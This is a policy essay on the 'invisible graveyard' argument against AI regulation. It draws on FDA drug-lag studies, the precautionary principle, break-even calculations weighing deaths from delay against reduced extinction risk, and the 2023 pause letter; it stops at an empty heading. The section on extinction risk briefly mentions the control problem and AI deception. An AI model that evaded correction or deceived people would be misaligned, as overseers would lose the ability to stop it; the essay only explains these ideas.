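# The invisible graveyard argument against precautionary AI regulation

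## What the argument claims

The invisible graveyard argument is an objection to cautious regulation. When a government holds back a product that would have saved lives, people die, and nobody can tell afterwards which deaths the decision caused. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before they can be sold, developed the argument over several decades. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who often uses the phrase, wrote in *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) that failure to see this graveyard "biases decisions in favor of delay".

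Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation have applied the same reasoning to proposals to slow, license or halt the development of advanced AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto covered by Fortune (2023) that any "deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI would have saved them is "a form of murder". Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, makes a milder case about medical AI. He cites a study in which delaying breast cancer surgery by eight weeks raised the risk of death by 17%, and by twelve weeks, 26%. He concludes that holding back AI that makes care safer will also lead to deaths. The study's figures are for patients waiting for surgery, so they are relevant to AI rules only if AI would shorten the wait.

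### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. AI will prevent deaths that would otherwise happen.
2. Rules on AI make that benefit arrive later.
3. So the rules cause deaths, namely those of the people who die in the interval and would have lived.
4. Nobody can identify these people, whereas the victims of a harmful product have names and families.
5. So regulators give the deaths too little weight, and make their rules too strict.

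The first three steps amount to a count of the deaths a rule causes. The last two describe how officials behave, and a reader can accept the count while doubting that description. Even together, the five steps do not show that a given rule is bad, because they leave out the people it saves.

"AI" in the first premise covers two things. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or reading mammograms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. In a second article on the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and raised the question of lives that AI might end. The first question is fair, but slowing only frontier AI could still delay cures, since frontier models may speed up medical research too. How much patients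 lose depends on the pass-through, which is the share of a delay in frontier AI that becomes a delay in benefits to people. If the pass-through is 1, a one-year delay in frontier AI delays cures by a year, and if it is 0, cures aren't delayed at all.

Substitutes also reduce the harm from delay. Tabarrok's post discusses a paper by the economist Casey Mulligan on the losses from FDA delay, which uses the covid pandemic as a main example. Until vaccines and tests arrived, people closed schools, worked from home and cancelled medical appointments. Where these measures worked, they reduced the harm from waiting. But nobody had tested them to anything like the standard the FDA sets for a vaccine, so the delay also pushed people into unproven alternatives. Similarly, a hospital that waits for a better diagnostic model still has its radiologists and older software, so it loses only the improvement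 the new model would have made.

### Why the deaths go unseen

The fourth premise rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. Frédéric Bastiat gave the classic illustration in *That Which Is Seen and that Which Is Not Seen* (1850). A boy breaks his father's window, and the father pays a glazier six francs to repair it. Bystanders conclude that broken windows are good for trade. They overlook the shoemaker, on whose shoes the father might have spent the money, because that sale never took place. In the same way, people overlook the patient who would have lived with an earlier cure.

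Bastiat accepted that visible benefits can outweigh unseen losses. In the same essay, he says he has nothing against an army of a hundred thousand men if the nation's security requires it, and objects only to people who count the expense itself as a gain. By the same standard, a country may accept later cures in exchange for safety, provided it counts the delay as a loss.

The fifth premise also needs a claim about incentives. A regulator can make two errors: wrongful approval, which lets a harmful product through, and wrongful delay, which holds a beneficial one back. (Writers who number the errors do so inconsistently. FDAReview's *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* calls wrongful approval "type 1", while a column in The Daily Signal calls it "type II".) Sam Kazman, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, regards the two as equally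 serious for public health, since both kill, but their consequences for the official are very different. An official who approves a harmful drug faces headlines and congressional hearings. The victims of wrongful delay seldom complain, because they know only that their doctors have nothing to offer them. Kazman quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find any case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, although hearings that criticised approvals had been too frequent to count.

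FDAReview relays a story from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend approval of recombinant human insulin four months after the application came in. The average review at the time took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying that the speed would look bad if anything went wrong.

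The two mistakes also differ in how long they last. A bad drug on the market leads to injuries, complaints and legal penalties, which tend to get it withdrawn. Keeping a good drug off the market causes no event that anyone would notice, so the error can persist for years. For this reason, FDAReview suggests that wrongful delay may be the more pernicious mistake.

This evidence comes from campaigners against the FDA's powers, and a supervisor's remark and a commissioner's recollection don't measure a bias. Kazman himself describes an exception. People with AIDS knew which drugs they were waiting for, organised, demonstrated at FDA headquarters in October 1988, and won somewhat easier access to experimental treatments. The comparison with AI is weaker still. According to FDAReview, drug companies are reluctant to antagonise the agency that judges their products. But *Confronting Catastrophic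 Risk* (2025), a paper on the duties of states under international law, recounts that technology trade groups publicly opposed a proposed AI safety law in California. The people who would gain from faster AI may be invisible, but they have lobbyists on their side, even if those lobbyists also have other aims.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The argument's natural target is the precautionary principle, which turns "better safe than sorry" into a rule for regulators. The principle has many versions. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, adopted by a United Nations conference in 1992, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form appears in the Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists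 drew up in 1998. Under it, regulators should act when an activity raises threats of harm, even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds the weak form unobjectionable but argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Strict testing of medicines protects people from bad drugs, but it also delays good ones, and some patients die during this "drug lag". Expensive rules may also shorten lives by making people poorer. A regulator who must avoid every step that could kill someone can therefore neither approve a drug nor refuse it. Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal partly to loss aversion. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new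 product might do and overlook the good it would do. He accepts that a reworked principle would be sensible if it gave careful attention to low-probability catastrophes and weighed the risks on each side.

Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, thinks this attack misreads the strong form of the principle. On his account, the strong form shifts the burden of proof to firms, which must research the risks of their products before harm occurs, but it doesn't demand an end to all risk or ignore trade-offs. This answers the charge that the principle leads to paralysis, but the harm from delay remains because the research takes time.

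Philosophers have tried to make the precautionary principle precise enough to use in calculations. One candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* tests it on two options, the first worth 7 or 6 depending on how the world turns out, the second worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which is worth one unit more in the bad case but eight less in the good one. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best available in the same circumstances and minimises the largest shortfall. The first option can fall short by 8 and the second by only 1, so minimax regret selects the second. The dispute over the graveyard is similar, because saving the people in it is a forgone benefit, and maximin gives such benefits no weight.

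The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that maximin applies only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, the threats are realistic, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the people choosing care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. But anyone who takes the invisible graveyard seriously will deny that the last condition holds, because the gains above the minimum are other people's lives.

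Some defenders of precaution argue in terms of costs and benefits, as its critics do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that when a harm spreads quickly and exponentially, as in a pandemic, waiting for fuller information can lead to losses orders of magnitude greater than those from acting early. In such cases, a cost-benefit analysis may favour precaution.

### Which rules are at issue

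The policies under discussion differ enormously in how much delay they could cause, but people who make the argument often speak of "regulation" or "deceleration" as one thing.

| Policy | What it requires | Where delay comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Developers report safety plans, test results or accidents | Staff time, with no waiting period |
| Audits | Outsiders check what a developer does | Little, unless release has to wait for the auditor |
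| Tests before release | Developers look for dangerous abilities before a model goes out | The tests, less those a developer would run anyway |
| Licences | A regulator must approve training or release | The review and the queue for it |
| Pacing | Developers deliberately slow frontier improvements without stopping | A gap that widens while the slower pace lasts |
| Pause | Training or release above some level of capability halts, for a fixed or open period | The length of the halt, less any catching up |
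| Permanent ban | Nobody may build AI above some level | No end date |

Of these, the licence is closest to what the FDA does, so evidence from medicines applies most directly to it. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that a class of policies would increase safety "without imposing significant costs on innovation". It wants governments to build institutions, information channels and legal powers now, and to avoid overregulating in the short term. If such policies really cause developers almost no delay, the graveyard argument barely applies to them, however strong it may be against a ban.

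### Extinction risk and the break-even sum

Extinction risk, the probability that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans, is the main reason for the proposals in the bottom rows of that table. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* divides the concern into two problems. The alignment problem is to give an AI system values that match human ones. The control problem is to keep the ability to correct or stop the system if its values don't match. Failing at both could leave no chance to try again. The comparison with medicines fails here because the wrongful approval of a drug tends to get corrected, which would be impossible after extinction. People who want delay hope to use the time for research that lowers the risk.

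In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat catastrophe as almost certain if superintelligence is built, and call for a global ban on building it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since disease, ageing and other causes already kill 170,000 people a day. He then models how long it would be worth waiting to build it. A much simpler calculation is enough to show what the two sides disagree about.

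Deaths caused by a rule = length of delay × pass-through × deaths per year AI would prevent

Deaths avoided by a rule = reduction in extinction risk × world population

The deaths caused by delay include more than those that occur while the rule holds AI back. Medical benefits would presumably build up over years, and a six-month delay would move the whole build-up six months later. Over all the years that follow, the total loss would equal half the eventual annual benefit. A rule breaks even when the deaths it causes through delay equal the deaths it is expected to prevent, so the reduction in extinction risk it needs is the number of deaths from delay divided by world population.

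About 170,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a rule that delays it by six months with a pass-through of 1 would lead to about 310,000 deaths. The rule would save as many lives in expectation if it cut extinction risk by about 1 in 27,000. With a pass-through of 0.2, the delay would lead to 62,000 deaths, and a cut of about 1 in 134,000 would offset them.

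Now suppose AI would end all deaths. A one-year delay costs 62 million lives, and the rule has to lower extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.25%. Each further year of delay adds the same amount again, so a pause that took five points off the risk would break even at a little under seven years. (Strictly, AI saves nobody in the futures where it kills everyone, so the toll of delay should shrink in proportion to the risk that remains. At 10% that hardly matters; at 90% it matters a great deal.)

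The two thresholds differ by a factor of 200. A factor of two comes from the length of the delay, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from one guess about how many deaths AI would prevent. The calculation also doesn't show whether a particular rule lowers extinction risk. A six-month licensing delay that doesn't change how developers build their models would lead to the 310,000 deaths without preventing any.

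People on both sides have made similar calculations in public. In a forum thread, *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?*, one participant said they would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series. Another replied that with 8 billion people, this means 800,000 expected deaths. On the figures above, a year's delay would result in the same number of deaths if AI could have prevented about 1.3% of that year's deaths.

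*guys i might be an e acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated how many deaths a ten-year pause would cause and prevent ("e acc" is short for effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress). Its writer guessed that the pause would cut extinction risk from 10% to 5%, and assumed that 60 million people would die each year until the arrival of an AI that would end those deaths. On these figures, the pause causes 600 million deaths and prevents 400 million. One commenter asked the writer to imagine a pause that only postponed an inevitable extinction by ten years. Counted in deaths, that pause adds 600 million and prevents none, although the people alive would together gain about 80 billion years of life.

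The objection is sound, because counting deaths treats a death at ninety the same as a death at nine. Extinction would kill people of every age, who have about 40 years left on average by Bostrom's rounding, while many of the deaths that better medicine prevents come late in life. If each of the 310,000 people in the first case would have gained ten years, the rule would lose 3.1 million life years, compared with the 332 billion that extinction would destroy, and the break-even would fall to about 1 in 107,000. In the second case the correction largely cancels out, because an AI that ended ageing would have given centuries both to those who die during the delay and to everyone whom extinction would kill.

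The sum also leaves out future people. This is correct on a person-affecting view, where only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. But on an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too. Extinction would prevent all of them, so the 8.3 billion in the second line is far too small. Another commenter on the LessWrong post raised this point and said it changes the calculation significantly for anyone who values those lives.

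## What studies of drug-approval delays found

Most of the evidence behind the argument comes from studies of drug approval. Since the early 1970s, pharmacologists and economists have tried to estimate the harm caused by slow approval, and their estimates range from a few thousand deaths to more than 100 million. The phrase "invisible graveyard" seems to be much more recent than the research.

### Where the phrase comes from

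Writers described the victims of drug-approval delays as invisible before the phrase "invisible graveyard" came into use. Kazman's 1990 Competitive Enterprise Institute essay uses the word for patients who died waiting for drugs to be approved. The economist Walter Williams titled an October 2010 newspaper column "Invisible Victims", and Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3493* (2021) reprints a passage from it.

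The earliest dated uses found so far of the full phrase "invisible graveyard" are from the summer of 2015. In June, Fight Aging!'s *Faster Cures and the Costs of Medical Regulation* (2015) included a text, apparently by a lobbying group, the Tomorrow's Cures Today Foundation, about "an invisible graveyard filled with people" who had died of drug lag and drug loss (medicines that nobody develops because testing costs too much). In August, Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that when the FDA fails to approve a good drug, the bodies lie in an invisible graveyard. Neither text presents the phrase as new, so it may well be older.

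Williams (2018) called the invisible graveyard a "term" and defined it in *FDA Policies Kill*. The covid pandemic then brought the idea a wider audience. Tabarrok (2021) wrote in *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More*, on Marginal Revolution, that "even normal people" could now see the dead. Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) estimated how many lives an earlier vaccine rollout might have saved in *How many people are in the invisible graveyard?*

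### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, marketed as an unusually safe sedative, and was eventually sold in more than 40 countries. The FDA received an application to sell it in the United States in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and in 1961 it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with them abroad, but few in the United States.

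Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Daniel Henninger explains in *Drug Lag* that until then a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days. The amendments also required proof of efficacy, meaning evidence that the drug does what its maker claims. Companies now had to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug and get clearance before testing it on people. The average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty months in 1967.

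Critics have complained ever since that the new requirement had nothing to do with thalidomide, which was unsafe and which the old law had stopped. They are right about the law, but Kelsey's case is still awkward for them. Her first worry was nerve damage. The delay protected Americans from a worse harm, birth defects, which came to light during the wait because patients in other countries had already taken the drug.

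### Measuring the lag

Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) compared the two countries over the decade to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States (77 against 21, according to Kazman). Among drugs that reached both countries, the United States was on average six months ahead from 1962 to 1965, before the amendments had their full effect, and fifteen months behind from 1966 to 1971. The United States lagged most in heart medicine. Between 1963 and 1973, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx*, the FDA approved none of the new blood-pressure drugs appearing in Britain.

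*The drug lag*, a later comparison covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain was first with 114 drugs, by an average of 60.7 months, and the United States with 41, by an average of 28.9 months. Across all 155 drugs, Britain's net lead averaged about three years, though critics tend to quote the five-year figure for the drugs Britain had first.

The gap has since closed or reversed. FDAReview's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, though hostile to the agency, reports that by 1996–98 approvals were the fastest in decades and that researchers thought the lag might be disappearing. A reader's comment under Econlib's *Make Drug Approval Easier* quotes a study of the 711 drugs that the United States or Japan approved between 2005 and 2022. The United States approved 633 of them, and Japan had not approved 280 of those. The classic figures therefore describe the agency as it was forty or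 fifty years ago, which matters if someone uses them to predict how a regulator will behave now.

### Turning the lag into deaths

Estimating how many deaths an approval delay caused requires two further numbers, the lives the drug saves each year and the share of patients who would have taken it. Kazman's example of misoprostol shows how much the estimate depends on them. The drug prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. In the 1980s such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, early reports suggested that misoprostol cut the number of ulcers fifteenfold, and the FDA took nine and a half months to approve it. If deaths fell in proportion to ulcers and everyone at risk took the drug, the review led to between 7,400 and 14,800 deaths.

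But the fifteenfold reduction was in the number of ulcers, which was a proxy for serious complications. In 1995, a trial of almost 9,000 arthritis patients reported that misoprostol reduced those complications by about 40%. Using that figure instead lowers the estimated toll to between 3,200 and 6,300, before accounting for patients who would never have taken the drug.

Critics most often cite beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower the risk of a second heart attack. They date the delay differently because the FDA approved different drugs and uses at different times. Alexander Tabarrok writes in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000) that the agency approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. It approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks in 1981, although clinical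 evidence had been available since 1974. Wardell estimated that another beta-blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Tabarrok puts the deaths from the whole delay at "probably tens of thousands". Williams estimates as many as 100,000, based on a 1981 FDA statement that timolol might save up to 17,000 lives a year.

The FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, said the agency had demanded long-term animal studies because some beta-blockers were suspected carcinogens, and that the suspicion now appeared correct for certain drugs. Wardell thought this concern absurd compared with a proven reduction in deaths. His reply is strong as a comparison of the size of the risk with the size of the benefit, but practolol itself is a poor example. Its British maker took the tablets off general sale in the mid-1970s, after long-term users had developed eye damage and scarring inside the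 abdomen. Wardell believed that doctors could by then keep the side effects trivial compared with the benefit. Other beta-blockers protected the heart without this problem, so his figure of 10,000 is best read as an estimate for beta-blockers as a class.

He also estimated, according to Henninger, that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because they couldn't get nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, and took more dangerous sedatives instead. For about five years, the drug was available in Britain but not in the United States.

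All of these figures assume that doctors start prescribing a drug as soon as the regulator allows it, an assumption that the history of aspirin casts doubt on. Pharmacies already sold aspirin, and clinical studies had shown for years that it prevented deaths after heart attacks. Yet when the FDA endorsed that use, one cardiologist estimated that wider use could still save as many as 10,000 lives a year. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* blames the agency for forbidding manufacturers to advertise the benefit. That may be part of the explanation, but doctors were free to recommend aspirin throughout.

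In a 1985 study that Tabarrok quotes, Dale Gieringer tried to compare the harm prevented by the FDA's extra scrutiny with the lives lost to delay. He used drug disasters in countries with looser rules to estimate that the scrutiny prevented 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. He put the lives lost to delay at between 21,000 and 120,000 per decade, which is two to twenty-four times as many. The comparison slightly favours the FDA, since a casualty need not be a death. Gieringer warned that the data were uncertain, and Tabarrok says in a footnote that nobody had carried out a large-scale study of deaths from drug lag.

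The highest estimate, which is self-published, is 102 million deaths between 1962 and 2024, with a 95% interval of 37 to 214 million. It is based on World Health Organization mortality data and an average "efficacy lag" of 8.2 years, which is the time between showing that a drug is safe and getting it approved. If deaths are proportional to the lag, each year of lag accounts for about 12.4 million. A lag of three years, roughly Britain's net lead in the 1980s, would give 37 million. Varying only the lag across its uncertainty range (4.85 to 11.5 years) gives 60 to 143 million deaths, so the rest of the spread must come from the other inputs.

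As a rough check, scaling Gieringer's highest rate from the American population to the world's over 62 years gives about 15 million deaths. The larger figure seems to be so much higher mainly because it treats all eight years of efficacy testing as lost time. That would be fair only if doctors had known at the start of testing which drugs worked.

### What the missing drugs were worth

Counting deaths one drug at a time leaves out drug loss. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) measured this loss by estimating how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model whose main predictor was the size of the prescription market two years earlier. The model fit those years well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, but the actual average was 16.

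Peltzman compared drug introductions in the United States and Britain to check whether chemists everywhere had run out of easy discoveries. He found that American introductions had fallen by 54% relative to British ones.

Congress had wanted to keep useless new drugs off the market. To see whether the missing drugs were useless, Peltzman looked at evaluations by the American Medical Association. Drugs that the association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962 than before. New drugs also kept their sales no better than before, though they should have if the FDA had been screening out ineffective ones. He then estimated how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs than they would have been charged, and subtracted the money saved on ineffective drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight*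 (1976) reported a figure of $300–400 million a year for preventable sickness and death, taken from the same work.

The result impressed economists more than officials. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, the President's Economic Report for 1975 cited it, but in 1977 the political scientist David Seidman described policy makers' reception of attempts to weigh the risks and benefits of drug regulation as "exceedingly chilly". The method values a drug by what people will pay for it, which works if doctors find out from experience whether the drug helps. But if a drug relieves a symptom and raises the death rate without anyone noticing, sales can stay high for years.

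Casey Mulligan's re-examination avoids that problem by studying generics, copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Doctors already know what these drugs do, so delaying a copy protects hardly anyone from an ineffective medicine. In 2015 the median wait for approval was 42 months. Approvals averaged 54 a month in the two years before Scott Gottlieb became FDA commissioner in 2017, 73 a month under him, and 61 a month in the two years after. Relative to other prices, prescription drug prices rose by 3.7% in the first period, then fell by 1.5% in the second and 5.1% in the third. Mulligan attributes much of this to competition, though he notes that changes in Medicaid enrolment could also have moved prices. By his estimate, easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but consumers gain more than they lose from this. He measures the savings in money and doesn't convert them into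 lives.

His other case is the accelerated approval of covid vaccines in 2020, whose net benefits he calls unprecedented. While Pfizer's application for authorisation was pending, Tabarrok posted a running total on Twitter of Americans who had died of covid since the company applied, which at one point reached 14,696. This total includes everyone who died in the interval, whether or not a vaccine would have reached them. Doses were scarce and protection takes weeks to develop, so immediate approval would have saved few of those people. But it would have brought the whole vaccination campaign forward, and most of the people saved would have been among those who died later.

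The best evidence on faster review comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees if it met targets for speed. Tomas Philipson and co-authors (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life years. As an extreme upper bound on the harm, they attributed to the law every life year lost to drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, about 56,000 in total. The gain was converted from a monetary value, not counted from patients who survived, but even the low estimate is about 2.5 times the upper bound on harm.

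### How strict a trial should be

Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo approached the problem from the other end, and asked what standard of proof would do least harm. Their 2015 analysis, which Tabarrok summarises in the FEE article, can be written in simplified form as:

Expected harm = P(drug is useless) × P(approval if useless) × harm of a useless drug + P(drug works) × P(rejection if it works) × harm of going without it

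In a trial of a given size, lowering the bar for approval increases the expected harm from approving bad drugs and reduces the expected harm from rejecting good ones. A bigger trial can reduce both error rates, but it exposes more people and takes longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harm of going without treatment from data on deaths and disability from each major disease, and the harm of a bad drug from data on the adverse effects of medical care. They looked for the trial size and approval threshold that minimized the total expected harm.

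The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the best figure for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, because patients have so little to lose that the extra risk would be worth taking. For prostate cancer the best figure was 1.2%, which makes the usual standard too lax.

Tabarrok thinks the analysis still understates the case against the FDA because it leaves out two things. Expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs, and wrongful approvals, unlike wrongful rejections, tend to get corrected.

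### The graveyard of discarded therapies

Defenders of drug trials also use the image of a graveyard. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people interested in AI risk, quotes the medical researcher Thomas Chalmers on "the graveyard of discarded therapies", which shows how many patients did better because they were in a control group. Only one in twelve drugs that enter human trials wins approval, according to a 2013 article on the Federalist Society's website that argues for giving patients earlier access. Some of the rest fail for commercial reasons, but many turn out to be useless or harmful.

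One example involves heart attack patients, the same group treated with beta-blockers. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, and in the 1980s doctors suppressed them with encainide and flecainide, which the FDA had approved. When researchers finally compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. Pfizer also had high hopes for torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol, until 2006, when a trial in about 15,000 people showed more deaths among those who took it.

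Two FDA officials wrote in 2015 that new therapies save lives only if they work. Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016), in *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, reply that large trials of survival are slow and often inconclusive, which delays useful drugs. They propose that the agency ask only whether a drug does what its label claims, such as lowering cholesterol, and leave doctors to discover whether patients live longer. But encainide and torcetrapib both passed that test, and an individual doctor could not easily have detected the harm from either. Some heart patients die even without a harmful drug, so a doctor with a few dozen of them can't see that the death rate has risen.

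Wardell could estimate the lives lost without practolol because researchers had already compared the drug with a placebo in heart attack survivors.

Tabarrok answers that efficacy testing doesn't need the FDA. Once the agency has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it for any other, and they often do. One survey found that 81% of AIDS patients were taking at least one drug "off-label". After researchers discovered that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, doctors began curing ulcers with antibiotics that the FDA had never approved for that use. On average, new uses appear in a standard reference work two and a half years before the FDA recognises them. This is good evidence that doctors can learn which treatments work without a regulator's order. It doesn't show that trials could be dropped, because off-label medicine also relies on trials and begins with drugs that have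 already passed the FDA's safety tests.

Wrongful approvals can also do more harm than Gieringer assumed. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even the lower figure is more than eight times Gieringer's worst case for a whole decade. Vioxx shows that one mistake with a popular drug can do more harm than decades of ordinary ones, though it isn't an example of harm that strictness prevented, because it had passed the FDA's review.

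Deadlines may make such mistakes more likely. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before the FDA's review deadline were several times as likely as other drugs to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed some of the data, and few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The finding is also compatible with Philipson's, because faster review can save more life years than it loses even if the decisions officials rush to make before a deadline are worse than the rest.

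Critics also rely heavily on drug withdrawals. Researchers who compared three countries found that safety problems had led to the withdrawal of about 3% of approved drugs in both the United States and Spain, and about 4% in Britain. Tabarrok calculates that the differences are not statistically significant. Critics argue that if American caution had made drugs much safer, the American rate should be clearly lower. But the withdrawal rate doesn't reflect how many people each drug hurt. Thalidomide would count as one withdrawal, the same as a drug that injured ten people.

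### How far the comparison with AI holds

Of the critics' arguments, the one about incentives applies most easily to AI. An official who licensed an AI system that went on to kill people would face the same hearings and headlines as one who approved a bad drug. But British regulators presumably disliked blame too, and for decades they approved drugs sooner than the FDA did. The FDA also sped up once its fees depended on it. Blaming regulators more for harmful approvals than for delays seems to push them towards delay, but it doesn't determine how long the delays are, and a legislature can counteract it.

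The comparison between drugs and AI is weaker on the size of the possible harm. A drug can injure only the people who take it (or, as with thalidomide, their children), and a company can stop selling it. The worst drug disaster in the United States before 1962 killed 107 people. Tabarrok's argument for leniency depends on mistakes being limited and correctable in this way. Human extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake, and even in a much smaller disaster, nobody could recall a model that people everywhere had copied. Montazerhodjat and Lo's formula sets a loose approval threshold for drugs that treat hopeless cancers, and it would set a very strict one where wrongful approval could do very large harm.

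Proponents can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that most AI products resemble ordinary drugs. A program that misreads mammograms, for example, harms patients at the hospitals using it, and those hospitals can switch it off. For such products the evidence from medicine applies fairly directly, and it favours quick approval wherever existing care is poor. Proponents can add that the death of a patient waiting for treatment is also irreversible. For frontier AI, anyone using the formula still has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, because a huge harm multiplied by a negligible probability may still be small.

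A second difference is that much of the delay critics blame on the FDA was spent on trials, which are how we know that beta-blockers save lives and encainide doesn't. Safety researchers may use a pause in AI development well, but they have no accepted procedure that ends with an answer, as a large drug trial does. They also can't test a risk of human extinction on a few thousand people and compare them with a control group. Kelsey was lucky that her country could wait and learn from its neighbours, but no country could do that with a danger that would reach every country at once.

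This makes the FDA's delays look better than the critics allow, and it makes a pause on AI harder to defend by pointing to the FDA. Proponents of faster AI go further and say that people learn more from using a system than from testing it before release. Gulfo and colleagues similarly argue that evidence from ordinary medical practice can exceed anything a drug trial produces before approval. This is plausible for faults that appear gradually and do limited damage. But learning from use can be slow, as with Vioxx, which was on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it.

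The last difference is that Peltzman, Philipson and the others studied changes to a system that already required proof before sale, and mostly found that it had become too slow. American AI developers can generally release a model without a regulator's permission, so the drug studies are weak evidence on whether to add rules where there are almost none. AI-designed drugs fall under both systems, since they have to pass the same trials as any other drug. The nearest precedent for a first safety check on AI is the law of 1938, which gave the FDA sixty days to object to a new drug. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* credits the pre-1962 FDA, along with lawsuits and voluntary institutions, with keeping unsafe drugs rare.

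Proponents reply that the 1938 law didn't last. Congress tightened it in 1962 after a single scandal, over thalidomide, even though the existing rules had kept that drug off the American market. Within five years, the average review took four times as long. Proponents fear that a modest AI licence would also be tightened after its first accident. Congress can also speed up reviews, as it did with the user-fee law of 1992, but by then the slower system had been in place for thirty years.

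## How the argument has been used in AI policy disputes since 2023

The first AI proposal that critics widely used this argument against was an open letter published in March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

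Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who helped found Google's deep-learning team, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He wrote on Twitter that he was seeing new applications in education, health care and food that would help many people, and that improving GPT-4 would help too. He didn't mention deaths or give any figures. No one had shown that GPT-4's successor would prevent even the 1% of deaths assumed in the earlier example of a six-month delay.

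The signatories had answered part of Ng's objection in advance. They wrote that they wanted no pause on AI development in general, only a step back from the race to ever-larger models. Hospitals and schools could have kept building on GPT-4 during the pause, so it would not have blocked the applications Ng could already see. It would have delayed improvements on GPT-4, however, and his objection did apply to that delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought six months was far too short. He declined to sign and called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt.

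Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has since given a different reason for rejecting the letter. The idea "made little sense back then", Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying the risks with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the pause would have failed the break-even test however few deaths it caused, because a delay that doesn't lower the risk saves no lives to offset those deaths.

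### Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism

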